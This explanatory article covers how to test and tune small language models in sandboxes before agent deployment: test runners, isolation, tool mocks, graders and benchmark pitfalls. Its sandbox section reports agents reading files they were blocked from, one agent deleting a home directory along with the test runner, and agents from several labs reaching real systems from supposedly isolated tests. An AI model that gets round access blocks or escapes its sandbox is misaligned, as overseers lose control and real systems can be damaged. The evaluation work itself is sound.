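# Testing and calibrating small language models in a sandbox before using them in agent systems

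## Why small models are used in agent systems and tested first

An agent system is software in which one or more language models choose actions, call tools and use the results over several steps. Most agent systems run on a large model, which is more capable but more expensive, and which usually runs on a company's servers and is reached over the internet. A small model can do some of the work on a laptop or a single graphics card, and it costs far less per call. Small models make more mistakes, though, and a model that matches a much larger one on one kind of call may fail badly on another. An operator therefore needs to know which calls a small model can handle before giving it any of the work.

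### One request, several calls

*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) examines the open-source system Wactorz call by call. Suppose a user tells Wactorz, "If the living room averages below 18 degrees for five minutes, switch on the heater." This request would set off a series of model calls. The first only classifies the request. Its prompt lists four labels (a direct command, a question about existing automations or a change to them, a standing rule, anything else), and the model has to answer with one of them in at most ten tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. This request is a standing rule, so it goes on to a planning call, in which the model receives a list of the home's devices and picks the kind of component the job needs: one that operates a device, one that runs on a schedule, or one that runs custom code.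 The model also fills in the arguments, which are the exact identifiers of the heater and the temperature sensor and the channel on which the readings arrive. A five-minute average needs custom code, so another call writes the Python, using a programming interface specific to Wactorz.

For a plain command like "turn off the TV", the model would take another branch and match the words to one entry in the full device list, or return an empty list if the home has no TV.

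A call site is a fixed place in the code where the program calls a model for one kind of job, such as sorting or code-writing. Sorting is a multiple-choice question with four options, while code-writing, the last step, requires programming with an unfamiliar library. Developers commonly use the same model for both, chosen for the harder job, so they pay large-model prices for sorting, which happens on every turn. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) describes the same habit in production systems generally, where much of the traffic consists of searches, lookups, record extraction and single submissions.

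The harness is the software around the model that supplies prompts and tools, parses the model's output, runs its actions and feeds back the results. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that the harness is largely a convenience for a strong hosted model. They argue that it can determine whether the task gets done when a model of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) runs on an 8 GB consumer graphics card.

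### The argument for small models

Most later work on using small models in agent systems starts from *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a position paper from the chip maker NVIDIA by Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025). They define a small language model as one that fits onto a common consumer device and responds quickly enough to serve one user's agent, and they call every other language model large. They avoided a fixed parameter count because it would soon go out of date as hardware improves, but they were comfortable calling most models below 10 billion parameters small as of 2025.

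Belcak and colleagues argue mainly that an agent uses little of what a model can do. Long prompts and careful management of what the model sees limit it to a few jobs, which it repeats with little variation, so a small model with some further training on those jobs (fine-tuning) should be enough. They add that a model trained on a single output format may be safer than a versatile one, because the code that reads the output needs the same format every time, and an occasional answer in a different one breaks the step. Since the program makes each call separately, the operator can also use different models for different calls. They recommend small models by default and large ones for open-ended reasoning or conversation.

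"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" cites published comparisons, many of them by the models' makers, as evidence that small models are capable enough for agents. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored about the same as 30-billion-parameter models in commonsense reasoning and code generation while running about 15 times faster. Salesforce's xLAM-2, with 8 billion, beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. The paper also says that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion. It estimates that specialised small models could reliably take over about 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in the workflow tool Open Operator and 70% in Cradle, which operates graphical programs. These estimates are judgements based on descriptions of what the three open-source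 agents do, and were not tested by swapping in small models and counting the failures.

NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the shift, and its post presenting the paper recommends its own Nemotron models and NeMo software for making it. The paper invited criticism and promised to publish it, but NVIDIA's page for responses carries only one letter, a friendly one from July 2025. Its writer, Alexei Novikov, adds a reason unrelated to price: many financial institutions cannot send personal data or banking secrets to a model hosted by another company.

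### What the opponents hold

Belcak and colleagues report that the objection they meet most often is that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, even on narrow tasks, because general understanding of language grows with size. Supporters of this view cite scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how performance improves with model size, and research suggesting that large models have a "semantic hub" that connects meaning across languages and kinds of data. Belcak and colleagues answer that scaling studies hold the architecture fixed, while small models now use their own designs. They add that fine-tuning can make a small model as reliable as needed, and that a small model can use more computation per answer. They also argue that the hub matters little once the agent system has broken a problem into simple parts.

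The answer about fine-tuning is a prediction, and the one direct comparison available supports it only moderately. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested models on 100 command-line tasks. Qwen3.5-9B, a general 9-billion-parameter model, succeeded on 42.0% of single attempts. Tmax-9B, the same model after further training for such work, reached 55.1%, and the large model GLM-5.2 reached 72.8%. The training therefore closed about two-fifths of the gap between the small model and the large one. Command-line tasks are long and varied, though, so this is a harsher test than the narrow calls that Belcak and colleagues have in mind.

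Other opponents question whether small models save money. A provider that serves one general model to everybody can keep its machines busy, while a specialised small model may sit idle much of the day, and someone has to set up and maintain the hardware. Belcak and colleagues concede that the answer depends on the case and is still unsettled. They also grant that large models have a head start in use and investment, which may persist.

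A later objection goes to the unit of account. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, compare models by the resources they use per completed task, because a task succeeds only if every step does and a failed attempt still uses energy. In their example model *a* gets each step right 95% of the time and model *b* 99%, and *a* uses a tenth of the energy per call. Over 20 steps *a* completes the task with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 and *b* with probability 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. If the system repeats a failed task until it succeeds, *a* needs about 2.8 attempts and *b* about 1.2, and the tenfold advantage shrinks to roughly fourfold. In general, with a cost *c* per step and a reliability *p* per step, a completed task of *n* steps costs about *nc/pⁿ*, and the two models break even at

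*n* = ln(*c_b*/*c_a*) / ln(*p_b*/*p_a*),

which for these numbers is about 56 steps. Beyond that length the small model is the more wasteful one. Siraj and Barbati saw the same reversal when they measured the energy use of 15 open models on two synthetic agent tasks. On tasks of 20 steps, a model of 3 billion parameters needed only a tenth as much energy for each success as one of 27 billion. On tasks of 100 steps, a model of 1.7 billion needed nearly four times the energy of one of 8 billion.

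Small models may still be cheaper for many jobs, but that depends on their reliability per step, which the operator has to measure for each job.

### How small is small

Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of "small." Suvarna and colleagues keep the definition based on consumer devices and the limit of about 10 billion parameters for 2026. Sharma and Mehta (2025), in their survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, allow 1 to 12 billion and occasionally 20 billion. Karmakar and Chatterjee extend the label to models of 32 billion. Skurikhin, Taylor and DeBardeleben (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, apply it even to Claude Haiku 4.5, which is available only as a hosted service.

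Many of the most favourable results come from models at the upper end of the size range, with 12 to 32 billion parameters, most of which the stricter definition would exclude. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that Gemma 4 26B, an open model, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 on their 30 tool-use tasks (60.0% against 59.6%). The best all-round local models in the home-automation study were the 12- and 26-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 4, run on a machine with 128 GB of memory. Both were compressed to four bits per parameter, a process called quantisation that can itself change how a model behaves. The 26-billion model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for any one token. This makes it fast, but the machine must still hold all 26 billion in memory.

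Results are less consistent below 10 billion parameters. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a harder set of command-line tasks, Suvarna and colleagues report scores of 28.8% for the strongest small models and 87.4% for the best large-model systems. A larger model can also do worse than a smaller one. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's test, the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 passed 24% of the single-tool runs, while the 8-billion version passed 84%. A good result from a 26-billion model is therefore weak evidence about a 2-billion model, and the next size up from a successful 2-billion model may still do poorly.

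### Moving calls to a small model

Belcak and colleagues give a procedure for the move in six steps.

1. The operator logs every model call that is not conversation with the user: the prompt, the output, the contents of tool calls and perhaps the delay. Encryption and anonymisation protect the logs.
2. Once the log holds enough examples (10,000 to 100,000, as a rule of thumb), the operator strips out personal and confidential data.
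3. A clustering program groups similar calls and so reveals the recurring jobs, such as recognising what a user wants or extracting data from a document.
4. For each job the operator picks one or more candidate models by their general abilities, their benchmark results for that type of task, their licence and their memory needs.
5. The operator fine-tunes each candidate on the logged examples of its job, sometimes by teaching it to imitate the large model's outputs.
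6. From time to time the operator retrains the small models, and the router that distributes the calls, on new data.

The list has no step for testing the candidate on the system's own cases, outside live use, and counting its failures before it takes over. Sharma and Mehta's shorter migration plan is much the same, but their advice on releasing updates does include such a check, in which any change first runs on a copy of part of the live traffic with all writes blocked. They give no measurements of what this check catches. The performance figures in their table of settings are illustrative, and they ask readers to fill in their own.

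### Why a leaderboard score is not enough

The fourth step uses a benchmark result in place of that missing test. Public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a shared set of tasks, are a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist. But Belcak and colleagues list reliance on general benchmarks among the barriers to adopting small models.

An average score over many skills hides how well a model performs the one skill a call site needs. Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters, passed 93% of Karmakar and Chatterjee's single-tool runs but 16% of the runs in which it had to feed one tool's output into another. Kasnesis and colleagues also found that the ranking of models changed from one call site to the next. Karmakar and Chatterjee consider the available benchmarks poorly suited to measuring individual skills, because tests of single function calls don't cover steps that depend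 on each other, and the longer agent benchmarks mix tool use with other difficulties, such as reading web pages or coping with online services that have changed since the test's release.

A model's score also depends on the harness it runs in. Wang and Huang ran four models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters (the two smallest at eight bits per parameter, the others at about four) in five harnesses on the same 18 tasks. The harness they built themselves had the highest mean score at every size, beating its rivals by 0.075 to 0.819 on a scale of 0 to 1. The widest gaps are partly due to one rival that required a reply format none of the small models could produce. Even so, a user who installed the wrong harness would have seen a usable model fail at nearly every task.

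Skurikhin and colleagues report a result that shows the same dependence. They combined pairs of cheap hosted models, including GPT-5.4 mini, and scored 97.34% on an instruction-following test, compared with 91.53% for the larger GPT-5.4 alone. But their system used the benchmark's own checking program to trigger up to two rounds of correction, which the single models did not get. An operator could repeat this gain only on jobs whose rules a program can check.

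### Trials in a sandbox and the two senses of calibration

The remaining step is to test the candidate on the job itself, with the prompts and harness it will use in deployment. Testers do this in a sandbox, an isolated environment that they can reset and where the model's actions have no effect outside the test. For the heater request, the sandbox could be a copy of the device list with a simulated heater. A trial is one attempt by a model at one test case, from a known starting state. Suvarna and colleagues, for instance, gave each model 32 trials per task, each in a fresh container (a disposable, sealed-off computing environment), and a program supplied with the task checked whether the attempt had succeeded.

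People often call the next stage calibrating the model, which can mean two different things. Confidence calibration concerns how well a model's stated probability of being right matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which she gave an 80% chance of rain. Small models can be poorly calibrated. Qwen3.5-9B estimated an 88% chance of success before attempting one command-line task, then failed all 32 trials. GLM-5.2 also estimated 88% and succeeded in 26 of 32. Correcting a model's stated confidence matters most where a system uses it to decide when to hand a case to a larger model.

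Setup tuning, the looser sense of calibration, means choosing the prompts, harness, output format and settings based on trial results. Karmakar and Chatterjee added one line to the system prompt telling the model to call the tool that submits the decision. On one planning task, the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3 then went from passing none of five trials to passing all five. It had been doing the work correctly but writing its answer as ordinary text. The same line did not help four other models, which failed before they reached that point. Small models may gain more from such adjustments. Srivastaya, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EffGen*, report that optimising the prompts in their agent framework produced a gain of 11.2% at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.4% at 32 billion.

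Kasnesis and colleagues use "calibration" in yet another sense, to mean the balance between acting and refusing. They worry most about over-action, in which a model acts on a request when it should not have acted.

Both kinds of adjustment are only as good as the trials behind them. People choose the test cases, and a real household will eventually ask for something nobody thought to include. A model may also pass a case once and fail it the next time. These limits leave open how much isolated trials can establish about whether a particular small model suits a particular job in a given system.

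## How a sandbox trial is built, run and graded

Suppose an operator wants to know whether a small model can write the code for the heater request. Besides the copied device list and the simulated heater, the test needs temperature readings and a way to check whether the code works. The operator also has to repeat the attempt with other requests and usually other models. The scores are comparable only if every attempt starts from the same point and only the model's behaviour affects the result.

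Most published work on such test setups used models well above 10 billion parameters. The same containers, tools and graders work with whichever model the operator plugs in, so the setups can be reused for small models, but the scores reported for larger models do not apply to them.

### One trial from start to finish

The test runner, the program that conducts the trials, first starts a fresh environment, usually a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). The runner builds this environment from an image, a stored copy of the files and programs it should contain. If the image fixes the version of every program, all trials run on the same software.

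If the runner reuses an old environment instead, one attempt can spoil the next. This happened in *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026), which connected 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to PegasusAI Studio, a website where scientists ask an agent to set up multi-step data analyses. The agents worked inside the real product, under the same user account as the test runner. In one trial, an agent's script made a file unreadable, and the next 30 trials failed because they needed it. Another time, an agent's process emptied the home directory, which deleted the test runner and 13 hours of results.

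Memory left over from earlier attempts can raise a model's accuracy as well as lower it. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) present a measurement system that controls separately whether files and an agent's memory survive from one attempt to the next. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, problems from a 2026 mathematics competition and let it keep notes from earlier attempts, with instructions to use them. Accuracy rose in one harness and fell in two others, so an operator who forgot to clear the memory could not have predicted whether the scores would be too high or too low. When attempts do share a memory, AlphaDiana runs them one at a time and does not automatically retry a failed one, because it may already have changed the memory the next attempt will use. If a sandbox fails to start under strict isolation, the whole run stops.

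Fresh environments take time and disk space. In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to repair bugs in software projects. Preparing an environment with Docker, a widely used container program, took about 90 seconds per task. When they replaced the containers with private directories that the operating system isolates from each other, the time fell to about 24 seconds, and storage for a set of 500 tasks fell from 605 to 89 gigabytes. They still suggest containers for tasks with strict system-level requirements.

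The runner next loads the starting state, which for the heater is the device list, a series of temperature readings, a clock and a heater that is off. A correct solution must be possible from that state, and testers can check this by running one. If they skip this check, they will count impossible tasks as failures of the model. Yuan and colleagues accepted an environment only if the known fix for the bug passed all its tests there. In *FDE-Bench*, Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) applied the same rule to 136 tasks in which an agent writes the configuration that turns application code into a running service. For 132 of them, they also confirmed that a second, independently written solution passed, which guards against a grader that accepts only one way of doing the job. They had to repair three tasks whose reference solutions or checks were defective.

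The runner then gives the agent access to the tools and whatever part of the network the job requires. Ding and colleagues sent their agents' internet traffic through a relay that permits only listed software repositories and logs each request. In normal use a person often approves risky commands, but an unattended test has nobody to approve them. Thareja and colleagues therefore switched off the approval prompts, and they conclude that such a test needs a separate boundary outside the agent's control. Testers also have to verify the isolation, because in 2026 agents from more than one AI laboratory reached real systems from tests that should have been isolated.

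A gap in the sandbox boundary can distort results even when it is otherwise harmless. To test whether the example files supplied with the product help open-weight models, Thareja and colleagues blocked access to them in 48 trials. The mean score, on a scale of 0 to 1, fell by 0.095 (p = 0.026), which suggested that the examples helped. The team would probably have published this spurious effect if they had not found in the logs that agents had read the blocked files anyway in 13 of the trials. With a block that the agents could not undo, the score barely changed (+0.009, p = 0.77). The earlier fall came from eight trials with very low scores, seven of which had ended before the agent wrote anything.

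A run also needs limits, since a model that repeats itself could otherwise occupy the machine indefinitely. Ding and colleagues gave every model the same limits: 35 to 55 tool calls and 20 to 35 minutes, depending on the task, and 200,000 output tokens. A tight time limit penalises a model that is merely slow. In the science-gateway study, the open-weight model with the highest score for building analyses (listed by the provider as "qwen3-small", without a size) reached the 40-minute limit on a turn in at least five of its 17 trials, while glm-5, another leading model, had a limit of two hours. A small model on a laptop may also be slow, so the operator should base the time limit on how long a user would wait and apply it to every candidate.

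The runner records every model call, tool call and reply, the tokens and time used, and why the trial ended. FDE-Bench distinguishes agents that submitted their work from those that ran out of steps, time, tokens or money. If the log doesn't record why a trial ended, one that ran out of time looks the same as one that gave a wrong answer. A full log also lets the operator apply a new grading rule without running the model again.

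Finally, the runner saves the files the model produced and destroys the environment. Grading happens just before this step or, as in FDE-Bench, afterwards in a new environment.

### What answers the tool calls

When a model calls a tool, the reply can come from the real tool, a recording, a program that imitates the tool by fixed rules, or another language model.

Real tools give the most faithful replies and work well when the whole system fits inside the sandbox. Ding and colleagues gave their agents working copies of Docker and Kubernetes, a program that manages containers across machines. Online services are harder to use because they change between trials. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two sets of research tasks once on the live web and once on stored copies of web pages. All four pairings of model and task set scored higher offline. In two of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which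 has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token, rose from 24.5% to 59.0%, and GPT-4o-mini rose from 30.6% to 68.3%. The other two pairings gained about 7 points each.

On the live web, some reference pages had disappeared and some sites returned empty or garbled text to automated visitors. Advertisements and menus also filled the model's input. The Qwen model took 4.3 steps per task in both conditions but read about 127,000 tokens online and 17,000 offline. Zhu and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the web's instability, because they had built the offline collection from the tasks' own reference sources and checked it by hand. The offline agents therefore searched a small, clean collection that contained the evidence. An offline score of this kind measures how well a model works from good material, and it probably overestimates how well an agent will do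 on the live web.

Recorded replies are cheap and identical every time, but they cover only calls made earlier. If a model searches for hotels within 3 kilometres and the recording has only a search within 5 kilometres, there is no reply to return. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines recordings with a simulator to fill this gap. In its 650 tasks, an agent plans a trip for a group of simulated users with conflicting wishes, using ten tools for maps, trains, flights, weather and web search. The recordings contain 253,533 real replies from these tools.

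The system puts each call's arguments into a standard form and looks for an exact match among the stored calls. If it finds one, it returns the stored reply. If not, it converts the call into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and retrieves the eight most similar stored calls with their replies. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then writes a plausible reply based on these examples and the tool's specification. The system logs the invented reply but keeps it out of the store, so the store contains only real data.

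Cheng and colleagues checked the arrangement by running four models in a second mode, which sent calls without a match to the real service. Group utility in the table is the average number of points a plan earns for meeting the users' wishes, minus penalties for violating them or splitting the group. The other measures are the average of four percentage scores.

| Model | Calls with an exact match (offline) | Group utility, offline / live | Other measures, offline / live | Standard deviation over three runs (utility; other) |
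|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37.7% | 7.21 / 7.14 | 41.33 / 40.78 | 0.02; 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.8% | 10.47 / 10.54 | 54.62 / 54.45 | 0.05; 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 62.6% | 6.97 / 6.92 | 26.88 / 27.11 | 0.05; 0.10 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 61.7% | 9.66 / 9.69 | 36.84 / 37.26 | not given |

The differences are small, at most 0.07 points of utility and 0.55 percentage points on the other measures. Cheng and colleagues say they lie well within the variation between runs, but GPT-5.1's gaps are about three times its standard deviation. Even so, a shift of half a percentage point would hardly change anyone's choice of model.

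However, the two modes differ only in calls without a match in the store, because the live mode also searches the store first. Such calls made up about a third of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's calls and over 60% of GPT-5.1's. An out-of-date train fare in the store would appear in both modes and cause no difference. The models also received different mixtures of real and invented replies, which makes them harder to compare. Cheng and colleagues tested two 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on the main benchmark but did not include either in this check. A small model that writes unusual arguments in its calls might depend more on the simulator.

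A rule-based mock is a short program that imitates a tool. For the heater, it could hold a table of devices, change a device's state when a call names a valid identifier, and return an error otherwise. It can answer calls that nobody recorded, and it keeps the changes made by earlier calls. But if its rules wrongly accept a misspelt identifier, the model will pass the test with code that fails in the house. Mocks suit a home with 30 devices much better than a travel search, for which nobody could write out all the possible replies.

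A language model can imitate almost any tool, even one with no recordings, but it may make up information, such as a train that doesn't exist. It may also contradict itself, for example by reporting that the heater is off just after the agent switched it on, unless the test runner gives it the current state. Cheng and colleagues limited both risks by giving the simulator real examples and simulating only services that look things up, so their results are weaker evidence about simulating tools that change something.

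### Choosing a grader

Exact match, the simplest grader, checks whether the model's output is identical to a stored answer. This works for the call that assigns a request one of four labels, but it works badly for free text, where "22" and "22 degrees" may both be right.

When the task is to change something, the grader can inspect the final state of the environment. Zhu and colleagues replay a reference run from the same starting point and compare its final state with the one the agent left. The agent may reach that state by any route, but a strict comparison will reject a different outcome that a user would have accepted. For the heater, the grader could supply five minutes of readings at 17 degrees, one degree below the user's threshold, and check that the heater comes on. It should then repeat the test at 19 degrees and check that the heater stays off, because code that always switches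 the heater on would pass the first check. Ding and colleagues test monitoring alerts in the same way, requiring an alert to fire when the grader introduces a fault and not to fire while the service is healthy.

An agent can also leave behind an environment that works only because of something it did outside its files, such as starting a missing service by hand. FDE-Bench therefore replays the work in a clean environment. The runner collects only the types of file that the task asks for and tears down everything else. It then places those files over untouched originals in a fresh sandbox, starts the service again and runs hidden checks, so manual repairs don't count towards the grade.

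The checks cover four things: whether the files build (*b*), whether the service starts and stays up (*r*), whether it behaves correctly (*e*), and whether it meets the rest of the specification (*c*), such as the ban on unencrypted passwords. Each counts as 1 or 0, and the score is

*s* = 0.25 (*b* + *br* + *bre* + *brc*).

A submission that doesn't build scores 0, and one that fails only on behaviour scores 0.75. A task counts as solved only if its submission scores 1. The seven models in the study, all from large providers, solved between 52.9% and 75.0% of the tasks. Of the 313 failures, 110 occurred because the service did not start properly or stay up.

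Ding and colleagues also tested the grader itself by submitting work that required no intelligence. One submission left the files unchanged, another copied the specification mechanically into configuration files, and a third started a generic program that only answers on the right port. None of them solved a task, but their average partial-credit scores were between 0.22 and 0.44. An operator who looked only at those scores could mistake them for modest ability. A fake health check, which reports that a service is fine without examining it, also passed the readiness stage, and only the later checks exposed it. Submitting an empty answer takes almost no effort, so the practice is worth copying when testing small models.

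Some qualities, such as whether an agent asked its questions politely, are hard to check with a program, so testers often use a language model as a judge. In the science-gateway study, GPT-5.6 rated each trial from 0 to 5 on up to seven criteria and had to quote evidence for each rating. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rate the planning conversations, then review its own ratings and scale them down where the reasoning was weak. This judge gave GPT-5.1 a score of 85.2 out of 100, but only 1% of GPT-5.1's travel plans passed nine programmed checks on details such as opening hours and a hotel for every night. Cheng and colleagues had told the judge to leave those matters to the program, so a reader who saw only its score would not know that almost all the plans failed the programmed checks.

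Testers check a judge against people, but people also disagree with each other. Zhou and colleagues had a model label the errors in failed attempts and compared its labels with those of two people on 42 selected attempts. The model's labels matched the people's 88.0% of the time, and the two people's labels matched each other 86.8% of the time. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and naming errors is a different task from deciding whether an attempt succeeded. For most call sites, a program should grade whatever it can check, a judge should grade the rest, and a person should read a sample of the judge's decisions.

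### Setup faults that look like model faults

A low score may come from a defect in the test setup. Thareja and colleagues recorded 82 infrastructure defects that could have changed a score. Two language models classified the defects by a fixed set of rules and agreed well with each other. They attributed 55 to the test runner or the grader, and classified 41 as having first looked like failures of the model being tested.

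In one trial, an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 asked the user a question, but the test runner did not recognise it as a question, and the trial ended with a score of 0.179. After the team fixed the runner, the same task scored 0.971. A later audit of 252 trials found six that had ended on a request the runner never answered. Another fault affected every model. The test computer lacked an operating-system feature that the container software needs, so the container build failed in all 33 trials that reached it. The team then switched the feature on and repeated the builds without calling any model, and 27 of the 33 succeeded.

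A slow environment often shows up as time-outs. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, commands run in Docker exceeded a 60-second limit 0.93 times per task with the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.88 times with the 7-billion one, compared with 0.39 and 0.31 without containers. These counts come from training, where the time-outs evidently did little harm, since models trained with and without containers scored within about half a percentage point of each other on a standard test. Time-outs could matter more during a test, because a single interrupted command may decide whether the attempt counts as a success.

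Memory limits can also decide the outcome of a trial. A container usually has a guaranteed amount of memory and a ceiling above which the system kills the process. If the two are equal, a brief peak in memory use while the agent installs a package can end the run. A very high ceiling may let agents solve tasks in ways the real machine could not support. Such settings can move scores on coding benchmarks by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the leading models, according to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). In Anthropic's internal experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, scores differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least resources (p < 0.01).

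The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method when they revised the time and resource limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than necessary, then looked for a reasonable setting that left the results unchanged. They also repaired faulty tasks and dropped those that had become too easy. Version 4.0 produces fewer time-outs and errors than 3.0. An operator with a few dozen test cases can set limits the same way in an afternoon, but if a small model will run on a modest laptop, the final trials should use that laptop's limits.

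Overloading a machine causes a fault that is harder to notice, because nothing crashes. Sandboxes sit idle while the model generates its next step, so testers are tempted to run more of them than the machine can serve at once. This can save a lot of money. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that processors and memory for the sandboxes made up 74.2% of the total cost of running GPT-6 Luna on Terminal-Bench 4.0. But when several sandboxes become busy together, each gets less than its share and everything running in it slows down.

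Li and colleagues measured how a machine's resource allocation affects scores on AlgoTune, a benchmark in which an agent must make programs faster. They rescored finished solutions under different conditions without changing the code. On a machine with reserved resources for each sandbox, the second score differed from the first by 1% on average, with a standard deviation of 5%. On an overcommitted machine, scores rose by 77% on average, with a standard deviation of 278% over 32 tasks, although some scores fell.

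This is an extreme case, because AlgoTune scores depend directly on running time. A test that only checks whether the heater came on would be affected mainly when a slow command hits its time limit. TideSand, the system that Li and colleagues built in response, delays the model's next tool call until the machine has enough free capacity to run it. The agent cannot distinguish this delay from a slow model. With TideSand, the average error fell to 4%. An operator with few trials can instead run fewer at once. Running a small model on the same computer as its sandbox adds another risk, because the two compete for memory and processor time.

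A reply that the harness cannot parse may also count as a failure, even if its content is right. For example, when Zhu and colleagues replaced a text-based command format with structured tool calls, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on a set of database tasks rose by 26.6 percentage points.

Testers need to record how a trial ended separately from whether its answer was right. AlphaDiana records wrong answers, failed executions and missing scores separately, and a retry replaces the earlier result rather than counting as an extra attempt. Researchers differ on how to treat failed executions. Ding and colleagues exclude errors of the test runner or the model's provider from the success rate, and they declare a model's whole evaluation invalid if such errors exceed 10% of its trials. Zhou and colleagues count execution errors as failures in their interactive tasks. Excluding errors can overstate the success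 rate of a model that caused them, for example by filling the memory with a runaway program, while counting them all lowers a model's success rate even when the machine was at fault. If more than a few trials end this way, the operator should report the success rate both with and without them and read the logs to find out whether the model or the machine caused the errors.

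## Testing a model on one call or one skill at a time

Once the sandbox works, the operator has to choose how much of the job each trial covers. For the heater request, a trial could cover a single call, such as sorting the request or writing the Python. It could cover a skill that many jobs need, such as feeding one tool's output into another. Or it could cover the whole task, from the user's sentence to a heater that comes on when the room is cold.

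Shorter trials make a failure easier to trace. If the model receives a correct plan and still writes bad code, the fault lies in the code-writing call or its prompt, whereas any of the calls may be at fault if the heater stays off in a whole-task trial. But only a whole-task trial can expose errors that arise between calls, such as when the plan names one channel for the temperature readings and the code reads from another. A series of increasingly difficult skill tests shows how complicated a job can get before a model starts to fail, but these tests usually use invented tasks instead of the operator's own.

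### Checking a single call

A model usually calls a tool by writing the tool's name and arguments in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Microsoft's *Evaluate Small Language Model Function Calling using the Azure AI Evaluation SDK* (2026) describes a simple grader for such calls and runs it on Phi-4-mini-instruct, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. The test uses 100 examples from a public dataset, each with a request, a list of available functions and the expected call. For example, if the request is "I want to take a photo", the model should call a function that opens applications, with "Camera" as the argument.

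The grader checks first whether the output parses as JSON, second whether every function the model named is in the list, and third whether the whole call is identical to the expected one. A model that fails the first check has a formatting problem, and nothing will run even if the function and arguments are right. A model that passes the first two checks but fails the third has chosen the wrong function or filled in the wrong arguments, which is harder to fix.

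The code is stricter than this description. It looks for the special markers that Phi-4 puts around a call, and it gives zero on all three checks if the model writes anything outside them or spreads the call over several lines. A correct call after an opening sentence would therefore count as invalid JSON. The third check also rejects two correct calls if they come in a different order than expected, even when the order makes no difference. An operator who reuses the code for another model has to adapt these rules first, or the scores will mostly reflect how that model formats its calls.

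### What function-calling leaderboards measure

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents the standard public test of function calling. Its simplest cases supply one function and require one call. In others, the model has to choose among two to four functions, call the same function several times, or do both. In some cases, no function fits and the model should make no call.

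BFCL grades most single calls by parsing them into a syntax tree of function name and arguments, then comparing this structure with a reference answer. As *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains, the method ignores differences in formatting and argument order but requires the right data types, so the text "22" fails where the function needs the number 22. Experts wrote some of the cases, and users contributed others from real applications. Version 3 had 3,951 single-turn cases and 1,000 multi-turn ones, according to *LoopTool* (2025). In the multi-turn cases, the grader compares the state of a simulated system with the expected state after each turn.

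Small models do much better on single-turn cases than on multi-turn ones. *TinyLLM* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) ran BFCL on seven models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Qwen3-0.6B scored 67.78% on the expert-written single-turn cases and 1.38% on the multi-turn ones. Qwen3-4B fell from 82.58% to 35.25%. xLAM-2-3b, which Salesforce trained for function calling, fell less, from 88.22% to 55.62%, and beat Qwen3-4B, a larger general model, on both. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, made no correct calls on the expert-written cases but still scored 20%, because in some of them the correct response was to make no call.

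The overall rank on the BFCL leaderboard now depends mainly on longer tasks. Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind BFCL, announced version 4 in July 2025. According to the documentation of EvalScope, a library for running benchmarks, web search and memory tasks count for 40% of the overall score, multi-turn conversations for 30%, and expert-written single calls, user-contributed single calls and cases where no function fits for 10% each. An operator who needs a model for single calls should therefore use the scores in the last three categories instead of the overall score.

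Some conversations in BFCL's multi-turn part leave out information that the model needs. BFCL's maintainers used to check that the model made no call until the information arrived, but they now check whether it does the job correctly afterwards. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) quotes this change from their change log. The newer rule gives no direct credit for waiting.

Choices made in running the test can also affect a score. For *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), the testers had to choose a parser for each model's calls, and they could not find out which format the developers of the Velvet models had used in training.

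A good BFCL score for single calls shows that a model can write a valid call when the list of functions is short. In Wactorz, the home-automation system from the heater example, the device-control prompt lists every device in the building and averages about 28,000 tokens for one of the hosted models. To learn how well a model handles such a prompt, the operator has to test it on the actual device-control call.

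### Five call sites in a home-automation system

Kasnesis and colleagues tested Wactorz this way. They wrote 280 cases for its five call sites, using the device lists of two real installations, a household and an office. Some requests appear with both lists, such as a command for a device that only the office has, so the right answer depends on which list is in the prompt. Nine models answered every case once, for a total of 2,520 scored calls. All ran at temperature 0, where a model picks its most likely next token.

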